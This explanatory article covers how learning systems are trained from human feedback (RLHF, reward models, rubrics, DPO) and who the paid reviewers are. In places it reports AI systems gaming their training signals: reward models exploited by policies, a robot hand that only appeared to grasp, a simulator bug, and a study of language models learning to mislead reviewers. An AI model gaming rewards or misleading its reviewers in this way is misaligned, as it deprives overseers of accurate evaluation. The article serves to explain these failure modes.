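# How People Train and Check Machine Learning Systems, and Where Human Judgement Fails

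## How people teach learning systems, and what there is to check

In machine learning, a program called a learning system picks up a skill from examples and feedback, without anyone writing out instructions for it. To write a junk mail filter by hand, a programmer has to list the suspicious words and senders. With machine learning, the programmer collects thousands of messages that people have sorted into junk and not junk, and the program adjusts itself until it sorts them the same way. What the system learns depends heavily on what the people who sorted the messages could tell apart.

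The neural networks behind current chatbots consist of simple processing units that pass signals to one another through connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. When the network makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model to a particular use, which takes less computing power but a great deal of human labour.

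Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The *policy* is the part of the system that chooses what to do or say. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from all the system's past observations and actions to a probability for each possible next action. An action could be a move for a chess program or the next fragment of text for a chatbot. The *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some tasks provide this number, such as a game's score or whether code passes its tests. Other tasks, such as answering an email or running a business, have no built-in score, so somebody has to judge how well the policy did.

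### The forms of teaching

A *reviewer* is a person who does this judging (companies also say annotator, rater, labeller or trainer). Reviewers teach in several ways, most of them familiar from ordinary life.

The simplest form of teaching is the label, a judgement about a single item. For example, a person labels an email by clicking "junk". A label can also be a number, such as a rating from 1 to 10.

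In a demonstration, the reviewer performs the task and the system imitates them. A driving instructor teaches this way by parking the car while the pupil watches.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) says comparisons are so common because people in the field assume that relative judgements are easier to make than absolute scores. In an eye test, for example, a patient can usually say which of two lenses is clearer but would struggle to rate either one out of ten.

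A *rubric* is a written list of grading criteria, like a teacher's marking scheme for an essay. OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics to grade medical answers. Each entry has a criterion, a point value that may be negative, and a note of whether the answer met the criterion, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The test has 5,000 conversations and drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Developers can also train systems on such grades. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an automatic check against a known solution as a rubric with a single criterion. Adding criteria and weights extends this method to tasks where correctness depends on several things.

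Finally, a person can correct a single step, as a piano teacher does by stopping a pupil at a wrong note and playing the right one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes a correction from a demonstration by its direct reference to something the learner has just done. Checking steps matters because a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that deduct points for spurious steps that a check of the final answer alone would miss.

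No form of feedback works best in every task. Metz and colleagues compared six kinds in ten simulated environments. Descriptions of which kinds of situation and action are good generally worked best, though demonstrations were best in a swimming task. But software generated all the feedback from a known score, so the comparison doesn't show which form a tired or puzzled person would give well.

A reviewer has to be able to do the task, or at least the step in question, to demonstrate or correct it, but only has to recognise good work to label, compare or grade.

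### Why people judge outputs instead of writing rules

People began training systems by judging their behaviour mainly because some tasks are hard to demonstrate or to write a reward for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what formula would capture a well-scrambled egg. Training on an approximate formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but this fails when the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours.

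The best-known example in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. No person can demonstrate a flip in that body. Instead, a reviewer watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked closer to a backflip. A network called the *reward model* learned to predict the picks, and the policy, a separate network that controlled the robot, was trained to score well on those predictions. (This is the basic design of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.) After about 900 picks and less than an hour of the reviewer's time, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. Meanwhile, the policy had accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

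The team also tried writing the rule by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the formula, which took two hours to write and multiplies the speed of the backward roll by small bonuses for things like height. It produced a backflip, but the team thought it was much less elegant than the one trained from feedback. This comparison is only suggestive, because the team both supplied the feedback and judged the elegance. A backflip has no official score, which is why the training needed a reviewer, and the evidence that the robot learned a good one is the opinion of people who watch the video.

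On tasks that do have a score, the same study compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning. With 700 human judgements, the method nearly matched it on a set of simulated robotics tasks, but results on Atari video games were more mixed. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) report in *Learning through human feedback* that the method failed in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout. For Qbert, Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were confusing and hard to evaluate. If they are right, the reviewer could not tell good play from bad and so could not teach it. In its post, OpenAI concludes that the method in general performs only as well as the reviewer's intuition about what looks correct.

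### The assumption that judging is easier than doing

All of this assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues stated this assumption in their 2018 paper. "Easier" can mean that evaluation takes less labour or fewer insights. Where the assumption holds, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes a decent argument that judging a solution is easier than producing one, because producing one requires searching through a vast number of possibilities, while judging one only requires examining it. People who could never solve a sudoku can check a completed one in a minute or two. Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea, the question of whether P equals NP. Most believe that for a large class of problems finding a solution is harder than checking one,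 though nobody has proved it. Taste seems to work similarly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) observes that people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone write it.

The essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defence of OpenAI's research strategy, gives everyday examples of judging being easier than doing. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. The essay's most quantitative example is the review of papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. However, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree on about 62% of them, and committees can agree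 and still be wrong.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests more directly whether checking is easier than solving, using language models instead of people. Three models wrote solutions to hard, open-ended mathematics problems, and human annotators marked every step right or wrong. Each model then marked its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model marked in agreement with the annotators was higher than the share it had written correctly. This supports the assumption that checking is easier, although the comparison slightly favours checking. Random guessing would mark about half the steps correctly, but it would not write half of them correctly.

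There are also counterexamples, in which checking is harder than producing. It is easier to sign your name than to judge whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is simple, but deciding whether a block of scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. The same essay also gives the example of food supplements. A buyer would need laboratory equipment to know whether the pills contain the ingredients listed on the label, and the market often fills with poor products.

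*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers an explanation for some of the cases where checking an answer is no easier than producing one. When a question has a great many correct answers, producing one of them can be trivial, while a checker has to be ready for any answer at all. Checking can also be hard when a question has very few possible answers. If a system answers only "yes", a reviewer who doesn't know the answer has nothing to examine. Leike and colleagues argue that checking becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. That is plausible for a proof, but less obviously true of an explanation that is fluent, relevant and mistaken.

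The assumption is a good rule of thumb, but it has known exceptions and guarantees less than it may seem to. A reviewer's judgement of an essay or a diagnosis is approximate. Picking outputs by such a judgement raises their quality on average, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* points out, but does not guarantee that any particular output is correct.

### True quality, the reviewer's verdict and the learned reward

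When judgement is approximate, three easily confused quantities differ. *True quality* is how correct and beneficial an output is, as unlimited time and expertise would show. The *reviewer's verdict* is how good a particular person, with limited time and knowledge, judges the output to be. The *learned reward* is the score a reward model gives the output after training on many such verdicts.

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what to take for a sore back. In a warm, well-organised answer, the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, with food to protect the stomach. The answer's true quality is very poor, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. A reviewer with three minutes and no pharmacy training finds it clear and considerate and gives it 7 out of 10. The reward model has learned from thousands of verdicts that reviewers like tidy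 structure and a reassuring tone, so it gives the answer the equivalent of a 9. A curt reply, "Not ibuprofen. Ask your pharmacist about paracetamol", might have good true quality but get a lukewarm verdict from the reviewer and an even lower score from the reward model.

The two gaps have different causes and need different remedies. Collecting more verdicts from the same kind of reviewer will bring the learned reward closer to what such reviewers think, but it will not fix the ibuprofen problem, because the reviewers missed it too. Fixing that requires better verdicts, for instance by using a rubric in which a physician has listed dangerous drug combinations as a criterion with negative points.

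*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) draws the same three-way distinction under other names, and one of its preliminary measurements shows that the three quantities can differ. Wen and colleagues gave students with programming experience ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The students mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so the researchers built an automatic stand-in for them that counted a program as good if it passed the two simplest tests. They measured true quality with the full set, which averaged 34 tests. The students' verdicts correlated with the stand-in at 0.59 and with actual correctness at only 0.49. Two students' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. The stand-in was a fixed rule, not a trained reward model, but it shows how a score can match reviewers' verdicts well by missing the same errors.

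True quality usually cannot be measured directly. Wen and colleagues could approximate it because their programs came with tests and their reading questions had answers that several people had settled on without a time limit. Hiring experts to work without a time limit is too expensive for large-scale training, and even they would disagree on some questions.

### Correct, beneficial, expected

A reviewer can also confuse whether an output is correct with whether it is beneficial. A reply to the man with the sore back that accurately listed every known interaction of warfarin might be of little use to him, because the one warning he needs would be buried in the middle. Advice to rest and keep warm may help someone with a cold even if the reason given for it is wrong.

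Reviewers may also judge whether the output matches what they expected, although nobody deliberately asks them to. This is the quickest question to answer because it takes no research, and a hurried reviewer can easily answer it instead of checking whether the output is correct. For example, a nurse who learned a rule twenty years ago may mark down an answer that follows newer guidance. When the form only asks which of two answers is better, the reviewer combines all of these considerations into one click, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them decided it.

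An experienced reviewer's sense that something is off is often right, but it can also be wrong. When a satnav sends a driver off the motorway for no visible reason, the road ahead may be closed or the map may be out of date, and the driver is surprised either way. Leike and colleagues compare two such cases from machine learning. One is Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in the program's favour. The other is a program that earns a high score by exploiting a bug in its simulator. Both are unexpected, but Move 37 achieved the win the programmers wanted, while the bug produced a score without the behaviour the score was meant to measure.

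When an output surprises a reviewer, either the output or the reviewer's expectation could be wrong. A reviewer who rejected whatever looked strange would have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37, but favouring unexpected outputs would have rewarded the bug. To tell which is wrong, the reviewer needs a check that doesn't depend on the expectation, such as playing the game to its end or looking up the drug.

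## How a judgement becomes a training signal

Training chatbots on human judgement grew out of the experiments behind the Hopper robot's backflip. In those experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in its simulated world, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores from a reward model. The software cut pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a reviewer. The reward model trained on the reviewer's choices, and the algorithm used its updated scores to adjust the policy further. The next clips came from the policy's new behaviour.

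For each pair of clips, reviewers could pick one, call a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the software discarded every "can't tell". The instructions told reviewers to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to go only by what they saw. For Hopper's ordinary task of moving forward, they checked which robot's centre moved further to the right and used the centre's height to break ties. Before judging clips of an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes.

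Reviewers could only teach what the clips showed. The official scores for the robotics tasks included a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints. The researchers removed this penalty because torques can't be seen in a video, so it could not reflect the preferences of a person watching.

The reward model was meant to save human time. A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and having a person score all of it would be too expensive. Reviewers spent 3 to 5 seconds on each comparison and between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each experiment. They judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that labour cost 36 US dollars at the minimum wage and computing cost 25 dollars, so reducing the human share further would have saved little.

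Reviewers' judgements sometimes trained a system better than a game's official score did. In the racing game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has few successes to learn from. Reviewers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and their judgements trained a better driver than the score did with the same algorithm.

### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, but reviewers only choose which option they prefer. Christiano and colleagues converted these choices into numbers using the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one item to the other. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives an estimate of each player's chance of winning.

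For two clips A and B, the formula is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted probability that the reviewer prefers A, and $e$ is about 2.718. $R(A)$ is the learned reward of clip A, which is the sum of the reward model's scores for each moment of the clip. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or a 73% chance that the reviewer picks A. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores, so adding 10 points to every clip would not change it.

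The reward model starts with arbitrary scores, and training adjusts them to fit the choices. A quantity called the cross-entropy loss measures how badly they fit:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \Big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\Big]$$

The sum runs over every pair that reviewers have judged. If the reviewer picked A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0. If the reviewer picked B, the values swap, and for a tie both are 0.5. Suppose the reward model gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the reviewer picks A and 1.31 if the reviewer picks B. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores of clips that reviewers chose and lowering the scores of clips they rejected.

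People also misclick and lose concentration, even when one clip is obviously better. The researchers therefore assumed that a reviewer answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers favour A, so the prediction becomes 0.9 times the original probability plus 0.05. This lowers 73% to about 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95% however large the gap.

The adjustment limits the effect of accidental clicks on the reward model. Suppose A is ahead by 8 points and the reviewer clicks B by mistake. Under the original formula, the click adds about 8 to the loss and shifts the scores strongly. Under the adjusted formula, it adds about 3 and barely shifts them. However, the adjustment assumes that errors are random, so it does not account for a reviewer who misjudges the same kind of clip every time.

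To use reviewers' time well, the researchers trained several reward models and mostly asked reviewers about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This method only roughly identified the questions worth asking, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Why feedback had to continue

Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens when all the judgements come at the start of training. For this test, software answered the comparisons using the official score. In the table tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots.

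The software's answers always agreed with the official score, so reviewer error could not explain the failure. The early clips came from a policy that could barely play, and the reward model learned to tell poor play from very poor play. As the policy improved, it reached situations that were not in those clips, where the learned reward was little better than a guess. Training pushes a policy towards high scores even when they are wrong, so the policy tends to find situations where the learned reward is too high. New judgements of the policy's current behaviour can correct those scores.

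In the main experiments, reviewers therefore kept judging throughout training, though less and less often. For the robotics tasks, they made a quarter of their comparisons at the beginning, using behaviour from an untrained policy. For the Atari games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 judgements, which gave more weight to the policy's recent behaviour.

### From robots to language models

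With a language model, the reviewer compares pieces of text instead of clips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Reviewers read the start of a passage and chose the best of four continuations. They were given four because, once they had read the passage, judging extra options took little more time. With 5,000 such choices, the team trained one model to write cheerfully and another to write descriptively. Reviewers preferred the cheerful model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases, and the descriptive model's in 86%.

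Summaries were harder and needed more data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Reviewers preferred summaries from a model trained using these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

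Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They started with GPT-3, a base model, and hired about 40 contractors as reviewers. The training had three stages:

1. **Demonstrations.** Reviewers wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
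2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, reviewers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The team split each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36) and fitted a reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. **Optimisation.** The policy answered about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model scored each complete answer, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to score higher.

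Reviewers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The instructions given to reviewers also shaped these results. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so reviewers had to guess what someone else wanted. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the team told reviewers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

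### The penalty for straying

In the optimisation stage, the policy does not simply maximise the learned reward. It also pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the version that has only learned from demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

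The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, in the first part over prompts $x$ and the policy's own answers $y$. The learned reward is $r(x,y)$. The fraction is the policy's probability of giving the answer divided by the starting model's. If the policy has made an answer 100 times more likely, the logarithm is about 4.6. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty takes 0.46 points off that answer's reward. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

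The last term is an average over ordinary text from pre-training, and it rewards the policy for still predicting such text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because training on human feedback had worsened the model's results on some standard language tests. The strength of the term is set by $\gamma$, and setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the version that Ziegler and Stiennon used.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from converging on a single way of answering and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Without it, the policy can produce nonsense that scores well. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on an automatic score for positive sentiment with no penalty, it produced phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

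Stiennon and colleagues then trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties. At first, reviewers liked the summaries more as the learned reward rose. With further training, the learned reward kept rising, but reviewers liked the summaries less.

Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the policy that best balances the reward against the penalty:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

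Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give two answers, and one scores 1 point higher. At a $\beta$ of 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000.

This relationship also allows training on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the formula in reverse to calculate an answer's reward from how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the starting model was. With that reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, the policy can be trained directly on reviewers' choices, without reinforcement learning.

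The penalty for moving away from the starting model may do no more than limit the amount of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured quality with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. With the penalty, the policy stopped improving sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model its quality was no better than without the penalty. Stopping training early would have had much the same effect. The paper cautions that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

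### Where human judgement enters training in 2025 and 2026

Developers now combine comparisons with methods that need fewer judgements of individual outputs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) describes a shift from judging each output to building reusable evaluators. The survey covers published methods, so it shows which kinds of judgement are in use but not how much any one company relies on each.

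Comparisons remain useful where a program cannot check the answer, as with tone or general helpfulness. Their weakness is the reward model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as an approximation with flaws the policy can find. The paper advises developers to make tasks checkable by a program whenever they can.

Yang and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 as models that did well in mathematics and code, where answer keys and automatic tests provide the training signal. In one widely used method, the model being trained answers the same question several times, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers match the answer key, those two get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and the average is 0.25. Dividing each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards gives the matching answers a training signal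 of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6.

Human judgement enters through the answer key and the tests, even though no person looks at any of the eight attempts. If the key is wrong, the same arithmetic reinforces the two wrong answers that match it. Somebody also has to decide what to reward besides correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mentions that developers may want to reward style, consistency and length.

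Developers can turn a rubric into a reward with the formula in *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which divides the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight of all the criteria. For the man with the sore back, a physician might give 6 points for warning against ibuprofen, 2 for mentioning a pharmacist or doctor, and 2 for a clear explanation. The friendly ibuprofen answer meets only the last criterion and gets 0.2. The curt answer meets the other two and gets 0.8. The physician's rubric therefore ranks the answers in the opposite order from the hurried reviewer, although the physician read neither answer. An AI judge, a language model that grades outputs, usually decides which criteria an answer meets.

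Experts can also write rubrics for checking the finished model instead of training it. In an experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), software generated the rubrics for training a model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, and expert-written rubrics graded the model on 500 others. The paper's conclusion that its generated rubrics work as a training reward therefore depends on the experts' rubrics being right.

Finally, people can choose and write general principles for an AI judge to apply. Anthropic introduced one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, such as being less harmful, and a reward model trains on its choices.

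### How one error spreads

A mistaken comparison can affect a reward model's scores on many problems, because each comparison adjusts weights that the model uses to score every output. A mistake in an answer key directly affects only the scores on that problem.

Suppose a reviewer prefers the ibuprofen answer to the curt one. Training can fit the reward model to that choice by raising the score it gives to anything that distinguishes the preferred answer, including its warm tone, tidy layout and advice to take a common painkiller with food. The reward model may then favour a similar answer for a woman with a headache who takes a different blood thinner, although no reviewer has seen her question. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, at most 60,000 human judgements shaped the rewards for 2 million of the policy's answers.

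One ranking error can put several wrong pairs into the reward model's training data. If a reviewer puts the worst of nine answers at the top, that mistake makes 8 of the 36 pairs wrong.

Scattered errors do limited damage because other reviewers' choices offset them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* goes further and argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. Errors that reviewers share are more dangerous because few choices offset them. Ouyang and colleagues split their reviewers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of reviewers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of reviewers in the remaining group with 69.6%. This small difference suggests that a reward model mostly learns what reviewers have in common, which would include their common mistakes.

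Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on reviewers' judgements of summaries, and it learned to copy sentences from the source text. They had told reviewers to penalise inaccurate summaries but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, and the team suspects that some reviewers looked for copying instead of judging the whole summary. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Reviewers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases respectively. The copying kept most of the summaries accurate, but the team had wanted a model that could put the main points in its own words.

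A reward model can make mistakes that its reviewers don't. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edited version was shorter, other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Later training can amplify a small bias like this. It can also produce behaviour with faults that reviewers can't see, as when OpenAI trained a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

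Errors in human judgements are hard to undo once training has started. Ziegler and colleagues collected judgements while the policy trained, so some of a careless reviewer's choices might already have shaped the reward model by the time the team identified that reviewer. Removing those choices and refitting the reward model would correct the scores, but the policy would already have learned from the old ones. The team recommended collecting judgements in batches, which leaves time to check each batch before using it.

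Even sound judgements can train the wrong behaviour if the software mishandles them. In one of the team's experiments, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the model still learned to write natural text. Reviewers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until training had finished. They later suggested giving every reviewer a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

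## Who the reviewers are and how far they agree

About 40 contractors supplied the judgements behind InstructGPT. By September 2026, some OpenAI projects could have more than 10,000. That figure comes from an internal document that Cox (2026) obtained for the news site 404 Media and reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

AI developers buy much of this work from firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake, which recruit the reviewers. Job adverts typically don't name the developer, and workers must sign non-disclosure agreements, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. The adverts ask for doctors, litigators, air traffic controllers and improv actors, among others.

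This demand for expertise is fairly new. Scale AI started with many contractors who labelled text and images, and gradually recruited better-paid people with doctorates and nursing degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI came to rely more on newer firms such as Mercor, which focuses on finding experts.

Pay varies widely. Mercor told CBS News that the jobs it recruits for pay $105 an hour on average. One of its listings offers psychiatry experts up to $350 an hour, while generalists who look for errors in AI search results get $50. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by a union and a campaign group, found a median wage of $15 an hour in 2025. The organisers advertised the survey on social media and through worker networks, so unhappy workers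 may have been more likely to answer. Its median and Mercor's average also cover different jobs, since many respondents rate search results or screen harmful content.

Pay at Scale AI's subsidiaries covers a similar range. The news agency AFP reported that one subsidiary, Outlier, offered experts $30 to $50 an hour, while another, Remotasks, paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that some of Outlier's British adverts offered less than the minimum wage.

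Even the well-paid jobs can end without warning. Longreads, a site that recommends articles from other publications, quotes a screenwriter named Fowler who says firms hired her for, and dismissed her from, seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. The company abruptly closed a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. This turnover is hard on the workers, and it means many reviewers are still learning a project's rules when they make their judgements.

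### What the reviewers do

Some reviewers rate the answers that chatbots give to real users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors for this, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review too. For each conversation, the contractor summarises what the user wanted, then critiques several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rates them from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*.

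Much of the contractors' rating concerns how ChatGPT words its replies. They mark replies down for flattery, emojis and claims to have had human experiences. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". The job pays over $50 an hour. One contractor called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines kept changing and were often contradictory.

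Contractors on Project Lily do not grade factual accuracy, though they flag obvious mistakes. So the ibuprofen answer for the man with the sore back could get a high rating from them. Tom's Hardware infers that OpenAI probably has other teams to check accuracy.

Other projects need people who know a trade. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) describes contractors who write tasks based on their real work in fields such as animal husbandry and aviation. The project, Stagecraft, pays 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at least $50 an hour, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). Each freelancer invents a person who does their job, specifies the goals and the documents to produce, and writes the prompts. Handshake reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it a third time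 before using it for training.

### One task from start to approval

A mathematics task shows in more detail how a correction enters the training data. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the pseudonymous writer circe describes the work of a friend, R, who signed up with Outlier while studying mathematics and philosophy. After a two-hour unpaid introduction and a one-hour webinar, he joined projects with code names such as Green Eggs and Ham.

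R begins by writing a question that has a single final answer, and the model has to find reasoning that leads to that answer. Suppose he asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. (His real questions had to be much harder.) The answer is 60, but the model writes:

1. Fifty of the numbers are divisible by 2.
2. Twenty are divisible by 5.
3. Five are divisible by both, so lines 1 and 2 count those five twice.
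4. The total is 50 + 20 − 5 = 65.

R marks line 3 as the first wrong line, because ten of the numbers are divisible by both, and corrects it. Line 4 also gives a wrong total, but only because it uses the number from line 3. The model restarts from the corrected line and gets 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. In R's experience, a fully correct solution typically took up to three or four corrections.

Other mathematicians on the platform have to approve each question and its answer. Outlier advertised the work at $50 an hour, but half of R's tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25. R also earned nothing for questions that the model solved quickly, so he could work on questions for an hour without pay.

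R's work ended when Outlier sent him a message saying it had deactivated his account for a violation it could not describe. Outlier did not let workers talk to one another on its platform, and R told circe that bots answered all his messages. His account shows that a reviewer may have to work with no one to ask for help, but it is one worker's experience at second hand, and other platforms may treat people better.

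### Hurry, sabotage and borrowed judgement

Firms often give reviewers an estimated time for each task. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who had such estimates felt the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. Of all the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey did not measure how accurate the workers were, but looking up a drug interaction, for example, takes time that an estimate may not include.

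Reviewers can finish faster by asking a chatbot. All three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed said the rules forbid this, and two said people had been fired for it. One claimed that colleagues use AI "all the time". Another admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice, and that it invests heavily in detection and immediately removes anyone it catches. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

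Anonymous accounts can't show how common it is for contractors to use chatbots to do their work, and the practice is hard to detect. The internal rules forbid the people who check other contractors' work to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. They have to look for repetitive words, heavy use of the em dash and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell a suspect which signs they noticed. These signs may work for written critiques, but when a contractor asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice, there is no prose to examine and checkers can only look at how long the task took.

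If a developer pays for human verdicts but contractors submit a chatbot's, the chatbot's mistakes enter the data labelled as human judgements. This can even make the data look better, because two contractors who consult the same chatbot will often agree, and anyone who measures their agreement will take it for a sign of quality.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

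They may be right, as long as few people do the same. In a choice between two answers, a random click is wrong about half the time, while a saboteur's is wrong nearly every time. If 4% of the judgements come from people who click at random, about 2% of the labels are reversed, compared with nearly 4% if they come from saboteurs.

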